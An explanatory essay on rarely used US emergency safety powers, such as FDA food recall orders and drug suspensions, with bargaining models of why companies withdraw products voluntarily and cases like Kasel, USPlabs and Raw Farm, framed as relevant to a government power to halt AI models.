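# Rarely used emergency powers as leverage for voluntary safety action, and what they imply for an AI halt power

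## What are emergency safety powers, and how seldom are they used?

Emergency safety powers let a government agency stop the sale of a product, or close a workplace, before the company has had a full hearing. Legislatures grant these powers because a full hearing can take months or years, and people may be harmed in the meantime. In the United States they cover food, medicines, pesticides, household goods, mines and trucks, among other things. Some agencies use their powers daily. Others hardly ever do, and the companies they regulate withdraw dangerous products anyway.

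The contrast between ordered and voluntary recalls is sharpest for food. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that oversees medicines and most food, gained the power to order food recalls in January 2011 under the Food Safety Modernization Act. By April 2026 it had used that power once, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Response to a Raw Dairy Toxic E. coli Outbreak* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. It issued that order in 2018 for kratom, a herbal supplement, after samples tested positive for salmonella. Companies recall food far more often without an order. *Food recalls are a changing mix without being mandatory*, a Food Safety News article on the Act's first decade, puts the FDA's recalls at around 96 a quarter. In a routine case in November 2026, a Brooklyn firm recalled 425 cases of dried fish after state testing found that the processor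 had not fully removed the internal organs, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Dried herring and croaker recalled in 31 states over botulism risk*.

Companies may recall food because the FDA could otherwise force them to, because they fear lawsuits and lost customers, or because they do not want to poison anyone. Which reason applies also matters for AI, since a government's legal power to halt a model might have most of its effect without the government issuing an order, or it might have very little effect.

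### Orders, agreements and the shadow effect

An **emergency order** is a binding government order to stop, withdraw or suspend something at once, before a full hearing. The company may still get a hearing, but only afterwards or in a shortened form.

**Voluntary action** is a recall, pause or shutdown that a company carries out without a binding order, whether or not an agency asked for it. The term covers both a manufacturer that recalls a product the same day it finds a fault in its own factory and one that agrees to a recall after three weeks of official pressure.

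A **consent order** is a binding order whose terms the company has negotiated and accepted, usually to end a dispute. Anyone counting orders has to decide how to classify these, since they are legally binding but the company helped set their terms.

The **shadow effect** is how much an agency's power to issue an order changes a company's conduct when the agency does not issue the order. Measuring it means comparing what the company did with what it would have done about the same hazard if the agency had no such power, which nobody can observe. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 companies each recall a product at an agency's request, and that 90 of them would have done so even if the agency could not have ordered it. The shadow effect is then ten recalls, so a count of all 100 voluntary recalls would overstate it.

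The comparison is needed because companies held recalls before regulators could order them. *Product Recalls* (Schwartz and Adler, 1984) cites 426 recalls by carmakers between 1960 and 1966, covering more than 8.7 million cars, although the first statute with a recall provision dates only from 1966. The FDA, too, obtained recalls for many years without any authority to order them. Many of the early car recalls were "silent", however, meaning that manufacturers told their dealers about a defect but not the owners. A shadow effect may therefore appear in how quickly a company acts, how much product it takes back and whom it tells, even where it would have held some recall anyway.

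### From a request to an order

Most emergency powers come at the end of a series of milder steps. Congress wrote the steps for food into the statute, so they are easy to follow.

When an inspection, a laboratory result or a cluster of illnesses points to a product, FDA staff ask the company to recall it. The company has no legal duty to comply with the request, though it remains subject to the general law, which forbids the sale of adulterated food and carries criminal penalties. A New York fish smoker refused such a request in October 2026, as Food Safety News' *FDA issues warning about cold smoked fish because of botulism risk* (2026) reported. The FDA published a warning to consumers and restaurants, and the firm agreed to a recall four days after its refusal, according to Infobae's *Retiran del mercado espadines ahumados vendidos en Nueva York* (2026).

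If the FDA wants to go further, it sends a letter entitled "Notification of Opportunity to Initiate a Voluntary Recall". *First FDA Mandatory Food Recall Order* (2018) gives its nickname as the "last chance letter". The agency may send it only after determining that there is a reasonable probability that the food is adulterated or misbranded and that exposure to it will cause serious adverse health consequences or death. The letter sets a deadline and describes how the recall should proceed. A company that ignores the letter has not disobeyed an order, but it has met the last condition for the FDA to issue one.

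The order binds the company immediately, but at first it only requires the company to stop distributing the food and to tell certain others in the supply chain to stop, according to FDA's *Annual Report on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority* for fiscal year 2024. The company may ask for an informal hearing, which must take place within two days of the order. The FDA must offer that hearing before it can amend the order to require an actual recall, with a timetable, progress reports and notice to consumers. If the grounds for the order are inadequate, the agency must withdraw or modify it.

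All this can happen fast. The FDA sent its letter to the kratom company, Triangle Pharmanaturals, on Friday, 30 March 2018, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues First Mandatory Recall Order* (2018). The company had 24 hours to comply, and when it did not respond, the agency issued the order the following Monday, according to the Associated Press' *FDA orders recall of salmonella-tainted herbal supplement* (2018).

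As a last step, a company can ask a federal judge to block an order, but it has to obey in the meantime unless the judge grants a stay. A judge usually has nothing to review after a voluntary recall, and little to review after a consent order because the company has accepted the terms.

Under US drug law, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, the cabinet member above the FDA, may immediately suspend a medicine's approval on finding that it presents "an imminent hazard to the public health". The manufacturer then gets prompt notice and an expedited hearing. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Imminent hazard to the public health* defines such a hazard as one that must be corrected immediately to prevent injury, even if nobody has been injured yet, and that should not continue while a hearing is held. Opponents of a suspension can go to court. The *Memorandum and Order* in Forsham v. Califano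 concerns a 1977 attempt to stop the Secretary from suspending phenformin, a diabetes drug.

The Secretary cannot delegate this decision, and the FDA has nothing else that works as quickly. In FDA's *Federal Defendants' Supplemental Brief* (2026), government lawyers told a Louisiana court that the agency can issue no interim orders apart from the Secretary's suspension. If a manufacturer is uncooperative, even ordering a change to a drug's label can take up to 75 days, before any appeal. The manufacturer has 30 days to respond to the FDA's notice, discussions can last another 30, and the agency then has 15 days to issue an order. The same brief says that the FDA often relies on less formal measures, such as safety announcements and requests for withdrawal. In April 2020, for example, it asked every manufacturer of the heartburn drug ranitidine to take the drug off the market.

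### How often agencies use the powers

Suspensions of medicines are also rare. One clear case is the 1977 phenformin order, which met resistance from doctors. *The Trials and Tribulations of the University Group Diabetes Program*, an investigator's memoir of a contested diabetes trial, describes how a committee led by diabetes specialists tried to keep the drug on the market. In August 2025 the FDA suspended the licence of Ixchiq, a chikungunya vaccine, but this is not counted as a drug suspension because the agency acted under the Public Health Service Act, a separate statute for vaccines and other biological products. Morgan Lewis' *Vaccine Suspension* (2025), a law firm's commentary, calls the agency's use of suspension up to that point "rare".

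Emergency suspensions of pesticides are also rare. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspended the weedkiller DCPA in August 2024, it said this was its first such emergency step in almost 40 years. The Consumer Product Safety Commission cannot issue an emergency order under its imminent-hazard provision; it has to sue and persuade a federal court. It went to court over aluminium house wiring in 1977, and the Justice Department sued over all-terrain vehicles in 1987. The vehicle makers settled through a consent decree, the judicial form of a consent order.

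Inspectors use emergency powers more often in mines and on roads. Federal mine inspectors can order miners out of part of a mine on the spot, either for an imminent danger or for certain repeated serious violations. According to the Mine Safety and Health Administration's April 2010 briefing to the President, inspectors issued 48 withdrawal orders for repeated violations in 2009 at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, where an explosion had since killed 29 men. Roadside inspectors can put a truck out of service until someone repairs it. About one vehicle inspection in five ends that way, according to national averages from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration.

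| Power | Who decides | Recorded use | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food recall orders | FDA | 1 | January 2011 to April 2026 | Congressional Research Service |
| Imminent-hazard drug suspensions | Secretary of Health and Human Services | At least 1 (phenformin, 1977) | Since 1962 | *Memorandum and Order* in Forsham v. Califano |
| Emergency pesticide suspensions | EPA | 1 (DCPA) | Almost 40 years to August 2024 | EPA announcement of the DCPA suspension |
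| Consumer-product imminent-hazard suits | Federal court, at the government's request | At least 2 | Since 1972 | The 1977 and 1987 suits |
| Mine withdrawal orders | Mine inspector | 48 at a single mine | 2009 | Mine Safety and Health Administration briefing |
| Truck out-of-service orders | Roadside inspector | About 1 in 5 vehicle inspections | Recent years | Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration averages |

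These figures use different units, and every row but the first relies on agency statements or individual cases instead of a complete annual series. They are still enough to show that the use of emergency powers is not inherently rare. One coal mine received 48 withdrawal orders in a year, while the FDA has issued one food recall order in 15 years.

For the frequently used powers, an inspector at the hazard makes the decision, often against a fairly concrete standard for things like worn brakes or accumulated gas. The order covers one vehicle or one section of a mine and lapses once the operator has fixed the problem. A drug suspension, by contrast, requires a cabinet member and can end a product's sales nationwide overnight. Agencies probably use orders freely when the disruption is small and local and hold back when it is large, though six powers are too few to establish this.

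### Why some sources count three food recalls

Sources disagree about whether the FDA has used its food recall power only once. Food Safety News counts three uses, in 2013, 2014 and 2018, and other accounts count two. The counts differ because of how the FDA describes its own actions. In its *Annual Report to Congress on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority* (2015), the FDA said it had "exercised its recall authority" for the second time by sending a last chance letter to USPlabs, a Texas maker of dietary supplements. The FDA sent the letter on 6 November 2013, and the company recalled the products three days later, so the FDA never had to order a recall.

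The November 2013 date probably also explains the "2014" in the higher count, since it falls in the federal government's fiscal year 2014. A footnote in the same report mentions an earlier use in 2013. That use cannot have produced an order either, because the FDA (2018) announced the kratom order as its first mandatory recall order for food. So there have been at least three formal uses of the procedure and one order.

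The power is rarely used even if letters are counted as well as orders, since the FDA has sent only three letters and there are hundreds of food recalls a year. Nearly every company that recalls food does so before the FDA takes the first formal step towards compelling it. If the power influences most recalls, it must be because companies expect a letter that the agency has not yet sent.

### Four explanations of rarity

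One explanation is that the threat is enough. Companies know that the FDA could order a recall, so they recall the product themselves and no order is needed. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the agency, said something similar when he denied that it was reluctant to use the power. He said that most companies work with the FDA to recall hazardous food quickly. Another explanation is that the power is too hard to use, because the proof, the procedure or the likely litigation deters officials. Or few hazards may qualify under the legal test. The agency may also be unwilling to act even where it could, out of caution, political pressure or sympathy with the industry.

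Refusals are much better evidence than compliance about which of these explanations is right, since a company that complies may have its own reasons. Suppose a company refuses to withdraw a product that clearly meets the legal test. If the threat of an order is normally enough to make companies comply, we would expect the agency to issue one promptly, because otherwise the next company will take the threat less seriously. If the power is too hard to use, there should be signs that officials wanted an order and gave up, perhaps a draft that the lawyers stopped. If the agency is unwilling to use the power, there would be no such draft. And if few hazards meet the legal test, such cases should be very rare.

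The kratom case fits the first pattern, with the refusal, letter and order all coming within days. Two refusals in 2026 are harder to interpret. Raw Farm, a Californian dairy, at first refused to recall cheese that investigators had linked to E. coli infections and then gave way, as the smoked-fish company did in October. The accounts of both cases mention no order. Each firm may have expected one, or the public warnings may have been enough. It would help to know whether the FDA had sent either firm a last chance letter. The statute requires the agency to report such letters to Congress every year, along with the number of companies that did not comply, so any letter should appear in the reports for fiscal years 2026 and 2027. The agency need not report informal requests, so a company that refuses one and never receives a letter is missing from the statistics.

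Researchers could also test whether the threat matters by comparing the speed and scope of recalls before and after 2011, or by comparing the FDA with the Department of Agriculture. The department has no power to order recalls of meat and poultry but still announces about a dozen a quarter, according to Food Safety News. Similar refusal rates and delays for comparable hazards would be evidence against the threat having a large effect.

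The claim that few hazards qualify looks weak for food. The FDA defines its most severe recall category, Class I, in nearly the same words as the statutory test for an order: a reasonable probability of serious adverse health consequences or death. Many food recalls each year fall into that class. The claim looks stronger for drugs, where a hazard must be too urgent to wait for a hearing. In the 1980s, Secretary Margaret Heckler turned down a petition to ban two anti-inflammatory drugs, phenylbutazone and oxyphenbutazone. Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler* reported that the FDA did not consider the drugs an imminent hazard and that Heckler concluded new labels could deal with the risks. A critic could say she was simply unwilling to use the power. Independent experts could help settle the matter by applying the legal test to the evidence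 she had at the time.

The difficulty of using the power is also a more plausible explanation for its rare use with drugs than with food. The kratom order took a weekend, whereas a drug suspension requires the Secretary's personal decision and risks a lawsuit from a company with a lot to lose. The Ixchiq vaccine offers a partial comparison. Acting under a less detailed statute, the head of the FDA's biologics centre suspended its licence one day after the manufacturer, in the agency's words, "did not indicate intent to voluntarily suspend distribution". The easier procedure may explain the suspension, but so may a change of attitude. Morgan Lewis reads the episode as a possible sign of new willingness to use the power.

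The phenformin case lends some support to the charge of unwillingness. In *Testimony Advising the FDA to Withdraw Troglitazone (Rezulin)*, Sidney Wolfe recalled that the ban came after his consumer group, Public Citizen, had sued the FDA. Wolfe was involved in the dispute, and the order of events does not prove that the lawsuit caused the ban. Better evidence would come from periods when an agency's leadership changed but the statute and the hazards stayed much the same. If the new leaders issued many more orders, that would suggest their predecessors could have acted but chose not to.

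## Why would a company give way to an order that has not been issued?

A company asked to withdraw a product can compare the cost of withdrawing it with the probable consequences of refusing, which might include an emergency order. Simple arithmetic shows when the chance of an order changes the company's decision.

### The company's choice

Suppose an agency asks a company for voluntary action that would cost the company V. The company believes that if it refuses, there is a probability q that the agency will issue an order, and that an order would cost it L. This figure covers the forced recall itself, lost sales, legal fees and the bad publicity that comes with an order. Refusing also exposes the company to other pressure, such as a public warning or lawsuits, which costs it r whether or not an order follows. The expected cost of refusing is therefore qL + r, and a company that only wants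 to keep its losses down will agree when

V ≤ qL + r

Suppose an order would cost the company $100 million, other pressure $10 million and the recall $40 million. If the company puts the chance of an order at 0.20, refusing costs it $30 million on average, so it refuses. Once that chance reaches 0.30, refusing costs as much as the recall and the company agrees. If the agency had no power to issue an order, refusing would cost only $10 million and the company would refuse, so this recall is entirely a shadow effect.

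Now suppose other pressure would cost the company $45 million if it refused, perhaps because supermarkets would drop the brand. The company agrees even if q is zero, so the order power adds nothing. In both cases, an outsider sees that the agency asked, the company recalled the product, and nobody issued an order. The power changes the company's answer only if V is more than r but no more than qL + r.

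The formula also implies a limit on how expensive a remedy the agency can get the company to accept without an order. The table shows that limit when an order would cost the company $100 million.

| Chance of an order (q) | Other pressure of $10 million | Other pressure of $45 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | $45 million |
| 0.10 | $20 million | $55 million |
| 0.30 | $40 million | $75 million |
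| 0.50 | $60 million | $95 million |

If other pressure is weak and the chance of an order is one in ten, the company would refuse the $40 million recall but accept a remedy costing $20 million, such as recalling only certain batches or changing the label. It could still announce a voluntary recall, so a weak threat would not necessarily reduce the number of recalls. The right-hand column shows that a credible threat can also matter when other pressure is strong. The company will carry out the $40 million recall anyway, but the agency could ask for more.

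All these figures are upper limits on what a company would offer. A company that thinks the agency would settle for a $25 million remedy has no reason to offer $40 million.

### The agency's choice

The value of q depends on what the company thinks the agency would do after a refusal. Let B be the safety gain from an order that stands, p the probability that it survives in court, and K the agency's own cost of issuing and defending it, including political trouble. The agency then issues the order only if

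pB > K

This is slightly too simple, since even an order that a judge later strikes down may prevent some harm in the meantime.

If an order would cost the agency $50 million, the safety gain is worth $200 million and the chance of winning in court is 0.8, the expected gain is $160 million and the agency goes ahead. If the cost is the same but the safety gain is worth $60 million and the chance of winning is 0.5, the expected gain is $30 million and the agency does not go ahead. A company that knew all these numbers would set q, the probability that the agency goes ahead, at one in the first case and zero in the second. So a company that sets q at 0.30 must be unsure about something, such as the strength of the evidence or how willing the officials are to fight.

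This makes it hard to learn much from a count of orders. If both sides knew everything, there would normally be no orders. If the agency was ready to act, the company would agree beforehand. Otherwise, the company would respond only to other pressure and the agency would let the matter drop. An agency with an effective threat and an agency unwilling to use its power could therefore both have issued no orders. Agencies issue orders when the two sides judge the situation differently. *Bargaining in the shadow of the law* (Cooter, Marks and Mnookin, 1982) similarly treats civil trials as a breakdown in bargaining.

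A government may also deliberately leave companies unsure whether it will regulate. According to *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards*, a theoretical paper on clean technology, a government can sometimes do best by regulating with a probability below 100%. Such a threat can be "time-consistent", meaning the government still wants to follow its original plan when the time comes to act.

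The agency's side of the model also explains why a very drastic power may not be credible. Suppose a legislature lets the agency close the whole company instead of stopping one product, which raises L from $100 million to $500 million. The agency also has more to lose from issuing an order, because closing the company may cause shortages and job losses, and the company will fight much harder. Judges may also want stronger evidence, which lowers p. If the company puts the chance of an order at 0.04 instead of 0.30, the threat adds only $20 million to the cost of refusing, compared with $30 million under the smaller power.

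For a catastrophic hazard, B may be so large that the agency would still act. A drastic power can therefore be a credible threat when the hazard is catastrophic but nearly useless when it is ordinary.

### Bargaining in the shadow of a court

The best-known account of how legal powers affect private negotiations is about divorce. Mnookin and Kornhauser (1979), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, start from the fact that few divorcing couples ask a judge to settle their disputes. They cite estimates that fewer than 10% of American divorces were contested in court, and an English study which found that parents contested custody or visits at a hearing in 6.9% of cases involving minor children.

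They argued that the law still affects the other couples, because each spouse can turn down any offer that is worse than what a court would impose. They call this fallback a "bargaining endowment". In their example, the law gives every mother custody and every father two weekends a month. The parents can still agree on something else, such as the father paying for more time with the children, as long as neither ends up worse off than under the court's arrangement. In the recall model, the company's fallback is refusal, at an expected cost of qL + r.

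Mnookin and Kornhauser also consider attitudes to risk, which the simple model leaves out. They describe a parent who would accept less than half of a child's time to avoid a coin toss for full custody. A company may be cautious in the same way. With a q of 0.25 in the first recall example, refusing costs $35 million on average, so a company that cares only about averages will refuse the $40 million recall. A small company that could not survive a $110 million loss might agree to the recall to avoid a one-in-four chance of that loss. The same power may therefore have a larger shadow effect on small companies than on large ones.

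The possibility of an emergency order may put less pressure on a company to settle than the possibility of a court ruling puts on a divorcing couple. Either spouse can take the dispute to court, where a judge has to decide it, so the couple know there will be a decision even if they may not know what it will be. In a recall, the agency can drop the matter, so the company has to guess whether there will be an order at all.

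The two situations also differ after a deal is made. Divorced parents often have to deal with each other for years, and each can retaliate informally. If a father stops paying support, the mother may make visits difficult, although most states' laws don't allow her to. The parents Mnookin and Kornhauser describe can therefore enforce a deal to some extent without a court. An agency may have similar leverage over a company that needs its approval for other products, but it has less over a company that sells one product and may soon close.

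Mnookin and Kornhauser wrote that no existing theory of bargaining allowed confident predictions of how a change in legal rules would change the outcome. *The Elusive Shadow of the Law*, a later interview study of a small sample of recently divorced men and women, still treats the extent of the law's influence as an open question. It hypothesizes that this influence depends partly on how a person frames a claim, how lawyers take part and whom the person turns to for information. Companies probably differ in these ways too. A company with experienced regulatory lawyers should have a better idea of q than one that has never received a recall request.

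### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, address the problem of a drastic power that nobody believes an agency will use. They recommend a range of increasingly severe sanctions, drawn as a pyramid because the agency should use the mild ones most. In their example, inspectors start with persuasion. If that fails, they send a warning letter, followed by civil fines, criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown and finally permanent loss of a licence.

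They contrast this with an agency whose only effective power is to withdraw a licence, for instance by taking a television station off the air. Such a sanction is politically impossible and morally unacceptable for all but the most extraordinary offences, so companies can ignore the threat in ordinary cases. The recall model gives the same result. An order to stop selling one batch might cost a company only $40 million, but if the company puts the chance of that order at 0.75, the threat adds $30 million to the expected cost of refusing. A $100 million order with a probability of 0.30 would add the same amount.

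The pyramid also addresses delay. In the simple model the company decides once, but in practice it can refuse today and agree next month. Ayres and Braithwaite cite work by Langbein and Kerwin showing that a company may gain from holding out even when it would benefit from complying eventually, because negotiation postpones the cost and may win concessions. Holding out becomes less attractive if each refusal leads to a more severe sanction. The FDA's two-stage food order has some of this structure, while the suspension of a medicine is closer to the television licence.

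This theory depends on the regulator and the company dealing with each other repeatedly. Ayres and Braithwaite build on the political scientist John Scholz, who modelled regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating in any single round but both do better over time if they cooperate. Scholz found that "tit-for-tat" will often work well for the regulator, who cooperates until the company cheats, then punishes it, and forgives it as soon as it complies again. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that starting with persuasion fails in a one-off encounter with a company that cares only about profit. They also cite reports of nursing homes whose owners let regulators close the homes rather than comply. Threats don't work on such owners, so only the order itself will protect anyone.

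Ayres and Braithwaite do not assume that companies know the true odds. They discuss Keith Hawkins's study of British water-pollution inspectors, who had very little power because courts imposed trivial fines. The inspectors bluffed, and talked about the humiliation of appearing in court instead of the size of the fine. A company's decision therefore depends on what it believes q and L to be. Bluffing is easy, but it may not work for long against companies that are ready to litigate.

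Companies can also comply out of a sense of duty. Braithwaite found that profit-making nursing homes often agreed to expensive improvements even where inspectors never prosecuted, and some managers explained that "it is the law". In the model this sense of duty belongs in r, since it would exist without the order power. Ayres and Braithwaite quote an estimate by Chester Bowles, who worked at the US price-control office during the Second World War. He thought that 20% of firms would comply with any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would probably comply, but only if the threat against the dishonest 5% was credible. This was an official's impression, not a measurement, but if it is roughly right, the shadow effect could be large even though few firms are determined to cheat.

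Open threats can also backfire. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a taxpayer who makes an honest mistake, meets an auditor who treats him as a cheat, and decides to fight. In the recall example, a threat that raises q by 0.10 adds $10 million to the cost of refusing, but if it also destroys goodwill worth $15 million in the same terms, it weakens the agency's position. This is why Ayres and Braithwaite want regulators to keep their strongest sanctions in the background.

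Ayres and Braithwaite call an agency that has enormous powers but never or hardly ever uses them a "benign big gun". The term comes from research on 96 Australian regulators, which found a group of such agencies. The Reserve Bank, for example, could take over banks, and the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal could revoke licences. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that the more severe an agency's top sanction is, the more cooperation it will get. But they say the data could not show how effective the agencies were. Agencies that were afraid to use their powers would have produced the same pattern.

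Their suggestion also seems to conflict with the earlier result that a more drastic power can be a weaker threat. The conflict largely disappears if the agency also has credible lesser sanctions, because a company cannot assume that a modest refusal will go unpunished. Braithwaite describes a hierarchy of such sanctions as crucial in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*. The theory gives much less support to a severe power without them.

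### Agreements under the threat of a new law

Economists have studied a similar problem in pollution control, where companies may cut emissions voluntarily because they expect legislation if they do not. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) is an influential paper on the subject. Segerson and Wu (2006) describe its model as a negotiation between a regulator and one company, or an industry representative, over how much pollution to cut.

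The working paper *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) finds that with a single company, there is always a voluntary agreement that benefits both sides, because an agreement can save administrative costs and give the company more freedom in how it cuts pollution. The company generally cuts more when legislation is more likely. If the probability is high enough, the cut can reach the level that is best for society as a whole, though this is not guaranteed.

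This fits the earlier point that a shadow effect may appear in the scope of a recall and not only in whether one happens.

With several companies, each may hope that the others will cut enough pollution to keep the legislature away. Segerson and Miceli found that this free-riding can make an agreement less likely, but it does not always prevent one. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that faces an emissions tax if it misses a joint target, and found that some companies still have a reason to take part. Free-riding matters less for an emergency order, because an agency can direct the order at the one company that refuses. But if several companies sell the same hazardous product, the first to withdraw it may lose customers to the rest, which raises V.

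Segerson and Miceli model a single negotiation in which both sides take the probability of legislation as given. The regulator has no reputation to protect in later negotiations, and it does not control the legislature that would carry out the threat. An agency that can issue its own orders controls the threat, so its past conduct should matter more.

Companies can also try to change the odds. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) treats the probability of legislation as the result of a lobbying contest. If a company in the first recall example could lower q from 0.30 to 0.20, the most expensive remedy it would accept would fall from $40 million to $30 million. It might therefore spend up to $10 million on lobbying or lawyers to do so. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) adds the possibility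 that a company may not fully keep its promise. A company can likewise agree to a recall and then carry it out slowly.

Laboratory experiments provide some support for the general idea. In *Voluntary-threat Approaches To Reduce Ambient Water Pollution*, Suter, Segerson and colleagues (2010) threatened participants with a pollution tax. The severity of the tax and the chance to communicate both seemed critical to the outcome. The effect of severity fits the model, where it corresponds to L, but the model does not include communication. Laboratory participants also have far less to lose than a company does.

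### Does an unused threat lose its force?

One objection to all these theories is that companies will stop believing a threat that nobody ever carries out. Suppose ten companies, as in the first example, each face a $40 million recall and put the chance of an order at 0.30. They then see an eleventh company refuse a request without receiving an order. If this lowers their estimate to 0.25, refusing now costs each company $35 million on average, which is less than the recall, so all ten refuse.

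The agency has a reason to prevent this. It might drop the eleventh case on its own, because the expected gain of $30 million is less than the $50 million cost. But if the other ten recalls depend on it, the order may be worth issuing. Companies that understand this should take the threat more seriously than the facts of their own case suggest. The argument works best for an agency that handles many similar cases in public. It is weaker if the hazard comes up once in a generation, or if other companies never hear about refusals.

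Unanswered refusals therefore weaken an agency's leverage more than disuse does. If every company agrees when asked, nobody has tested the agency, so the absence of orders gives the next company no reason to lower q. Ayres and Braithwaite compare this to nuclear deterrence, which can work without anyone using the weapons.

Long disuse may still weaken a power in other ways. Experienced officials leave, and judges never get the chance to clarify what evidence an order requires. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that an agency that rarely uses a great power could lose in court or retreat politically the first time it tries. They also think a single famous victory over a powerful company could support an agency's reputation for a long time. Officials' public statements may matter too. In 1987 the chairman of the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal said that gaps in the law had made the tribunal "a toothless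 tiger", although it still had large powers in other areas. Ayres and Braithwaite wondered whether broadcasters then took it less seriously in general, but had no evidence either way.

Concern for its reputation can also make an agency avoid doubtful cases. If it issues an order and loses in court, or openly gives up, later companies will lower their estimate of q. It may therefore prefer to accept a small remedy and announce that the company has cooperated.

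## Do food and drug companies withdraw products because the FDA could force them to?

Food is a good place to check whether the threat of a forced recall changes what companies do, because the FDA gained the power to order food recalls on a known date, 4 January 2011. It has sent only three formal letters threatening to use that power, each to a company whose product was still on the market after the FDA had objected to it. In 2026 another company openly refused a recall for weeks, and the FDA issued no order.

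### What the 2011 statute allows

Under section 350l of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the FDA "shall" give a company the chance to recall a food voluntarily once the food meets the legal test. If the company does not recall it, the agency "may", but does not have to, order the company to stop distribution, with the offer of a hearing within two days. A company that refuses therefore cannot tell from the statute whether an order will follow.

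Only the FDA Commissioner can order a recall or cancel a recall order, so an inspector who finds a hazard has to persuade the head of the agency. The standard of evidence is fairly loose. The agency may rely on information it obtains by any means. Congress evidently expected that the FDA might sometimes order a recall without a positive laboratory result, because the agency's annual report to Congress must describe any ordered recall in which no test had confirmed the adulteration.

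Defying a recall order is illegal, and the company may have to pay civil penalties and fees to the FDA, according to FDA Law Blog. Damage to its reputation may matter more. A food-industry lawyer and a colleague warned in Food Safety Magazine's *Preparation Is Key to Staying off FSMA's Annual Mandatory Recall Report* (2014) that an ordered recall could be "especially disastrous", because customers would conclude that the company had protected them only after the government intervened. If most companies believe this, they have a reason to act before they receive an order, even when they expect to recall the product eventually.

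### Three formal letters

Kasel Associates Industries made pet treats in Denver. In 2012, officials found salmonella in all the finished treats they sampled and in 48 of 87 samples from the factory itself, according to the FDA's first annual report on the recall power. Kasel recalled several lots that autumn but refused to recall everything it had made between 20 April and 19 September, including one product that had tested positive.

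On 13 February 2013 the FDA inspected the factory again. It decided that Kasel had corrected enough that a seizure or an injunction was unnecessary, but the older treats were still on sale. The agency sent Kasel its formal letter that day, giving the company two business days to say whether it would recall them. Kasel announced the full recall on 19 February.

Kasel had spent months with the contamination, possible lawsuits and the reaction of retailers such as Target and Petco to consider, and had settled on a narrow recall. The FDA's report describes no new test results in February, so the letter is the most likely reason for the change. The shadow effect here was to widen an existing recall.

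USPlabs, the Texas supplement maker, is a less clear case because the FDA's letter contained new evidence as well as a threat. On 11 October 2013 the agency had warned the company that two of its supplements were adulterated because they contained aegeline, a new ingredient for which USPlabs had not given the FDA the required evidence of safety. The agency said it could take enforcement action if the company did not stop distributing them immediately.

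The formal letter of 6 November linked one of the supplements, OxyElite Pro, to an outbreak of liver disease that began in Hawaii. FDA's second annual report says the agency had reviewed the medical records of 46 patients. Of these, 27 had taken OxyElite Pro before falling ill, and 17 of the 27 had taken no other supplement. One patient had died. USPlabs recalled the products three days after the letter and added another flavour to the recall on 19 November.

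The FDA also issued three public advisories connected with the letter. A company that had resisted when the issue was a missing safety filing might well have given in once the public knew about liver failure, even if the FDA could not order a recall. The quick response is consistent with the recall power having influenced the company, but does not show that it did.

The FDA's 2018 letter to the kratom company Triangle Pharmanaturals did not bring about a voluntary recall. Six samples of the company's products had tested positive for salmonella, two collected by Oregon health officials and four by the FDA. According to the FDA's announcement of the recall order, the company denied investigators access to its records and its employees would not discuss the findings. The day after sending the letter, the FDA ordered Triangle to stop distribution. Triangle did not ask for a hearing, and the FDA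 then ordered a recall.

Triangle may not have believed the FDA's threat, or it may not have cared. The FDA carried it out within days, which gave other companies a reason to take the next letter seriously. They learned less about what would happen if they fought back, because Triangle never contested the order.

### Raw Farm's refusal in 2026

Raw Farm, in California, is the largest raw-milk farm in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service. On 15 March 2026 the FDA announced that it had recommended a voluntary withdrawal of the farm's unpasteurised cheese and that the farm had declined. The FDA's *Outbreak Investigation of E. coli O157:H7* (2026) records that by then seven people in three states had caught closely related strains of the bacterium. Officials had interviewed three of them about what they ate, and all three reported eating Raw Farm's cheddar.

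By 26 March officials knew of nine cases and had interviewed eight people. The seven who could name the brand of raw dairy they had consumed all named Raw Farm. Five had eaten its cheddar in 2026, and two had drunk its milk in 2025. More than half of the nine patients were children under five, and one had developed a serious kidney condition.

The farm replied that nobody had found the bacterium in its cheese. Its founder, Mark McAfee, said its laboratory had 14,000 negative results for the period (Henderson 2026, *Raw Farm E. coli Outbreak Ends*). California's health department still considered the farm the source, noting that the retail samples it had tested might have come from different batches than the cheese people had eaten.

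On 20 March ten House Democrats from the Food Safety Caucus joined in, telling both Raw Farm and the FDA to get the cheese off the shelves. They said the agency must use its mandatory recall power if the farm kept refusing, according to the Office of Rosa DeLauro's *DeLauro, Food Safety Caucus to Raw Farm, FDA* (2026). They also offered to strengthen that power if the FDA needed it.

The FDA then repeated its recommendation and reported on 30 March that the farm had not responded. By then FDA inspectors were on site collecting samples. On 2 April Raw Farm recalled certain batches of cheddar "under protest". The recall covered about 170,000 pounds of cheese worth an estimated $1.5 million, according to HealthDay's *Disputing Link, Raw Dairy Farm Recalls Raw Cheese After Outbreak* (2026). Five days later the farm withdrew the words "under protest". Its revised notice, *Voluntary Recall* (2026),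 gave public health as the reason but still disputed that the farm had caused the outbreak.

The FDA eventually tested 19 samples of the cheddar. One tested positive, but for a strain from a different outbreak in 2025, and none of the patients in that outbreak had reported consuming Raw Farm products. The contaminated cheese had not reached shops. The last known illness in the 2026 outbreak began on 20 February, so the refusal led to no recorded infections, though the FDA could not have known this in March.

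### Why was there no order?

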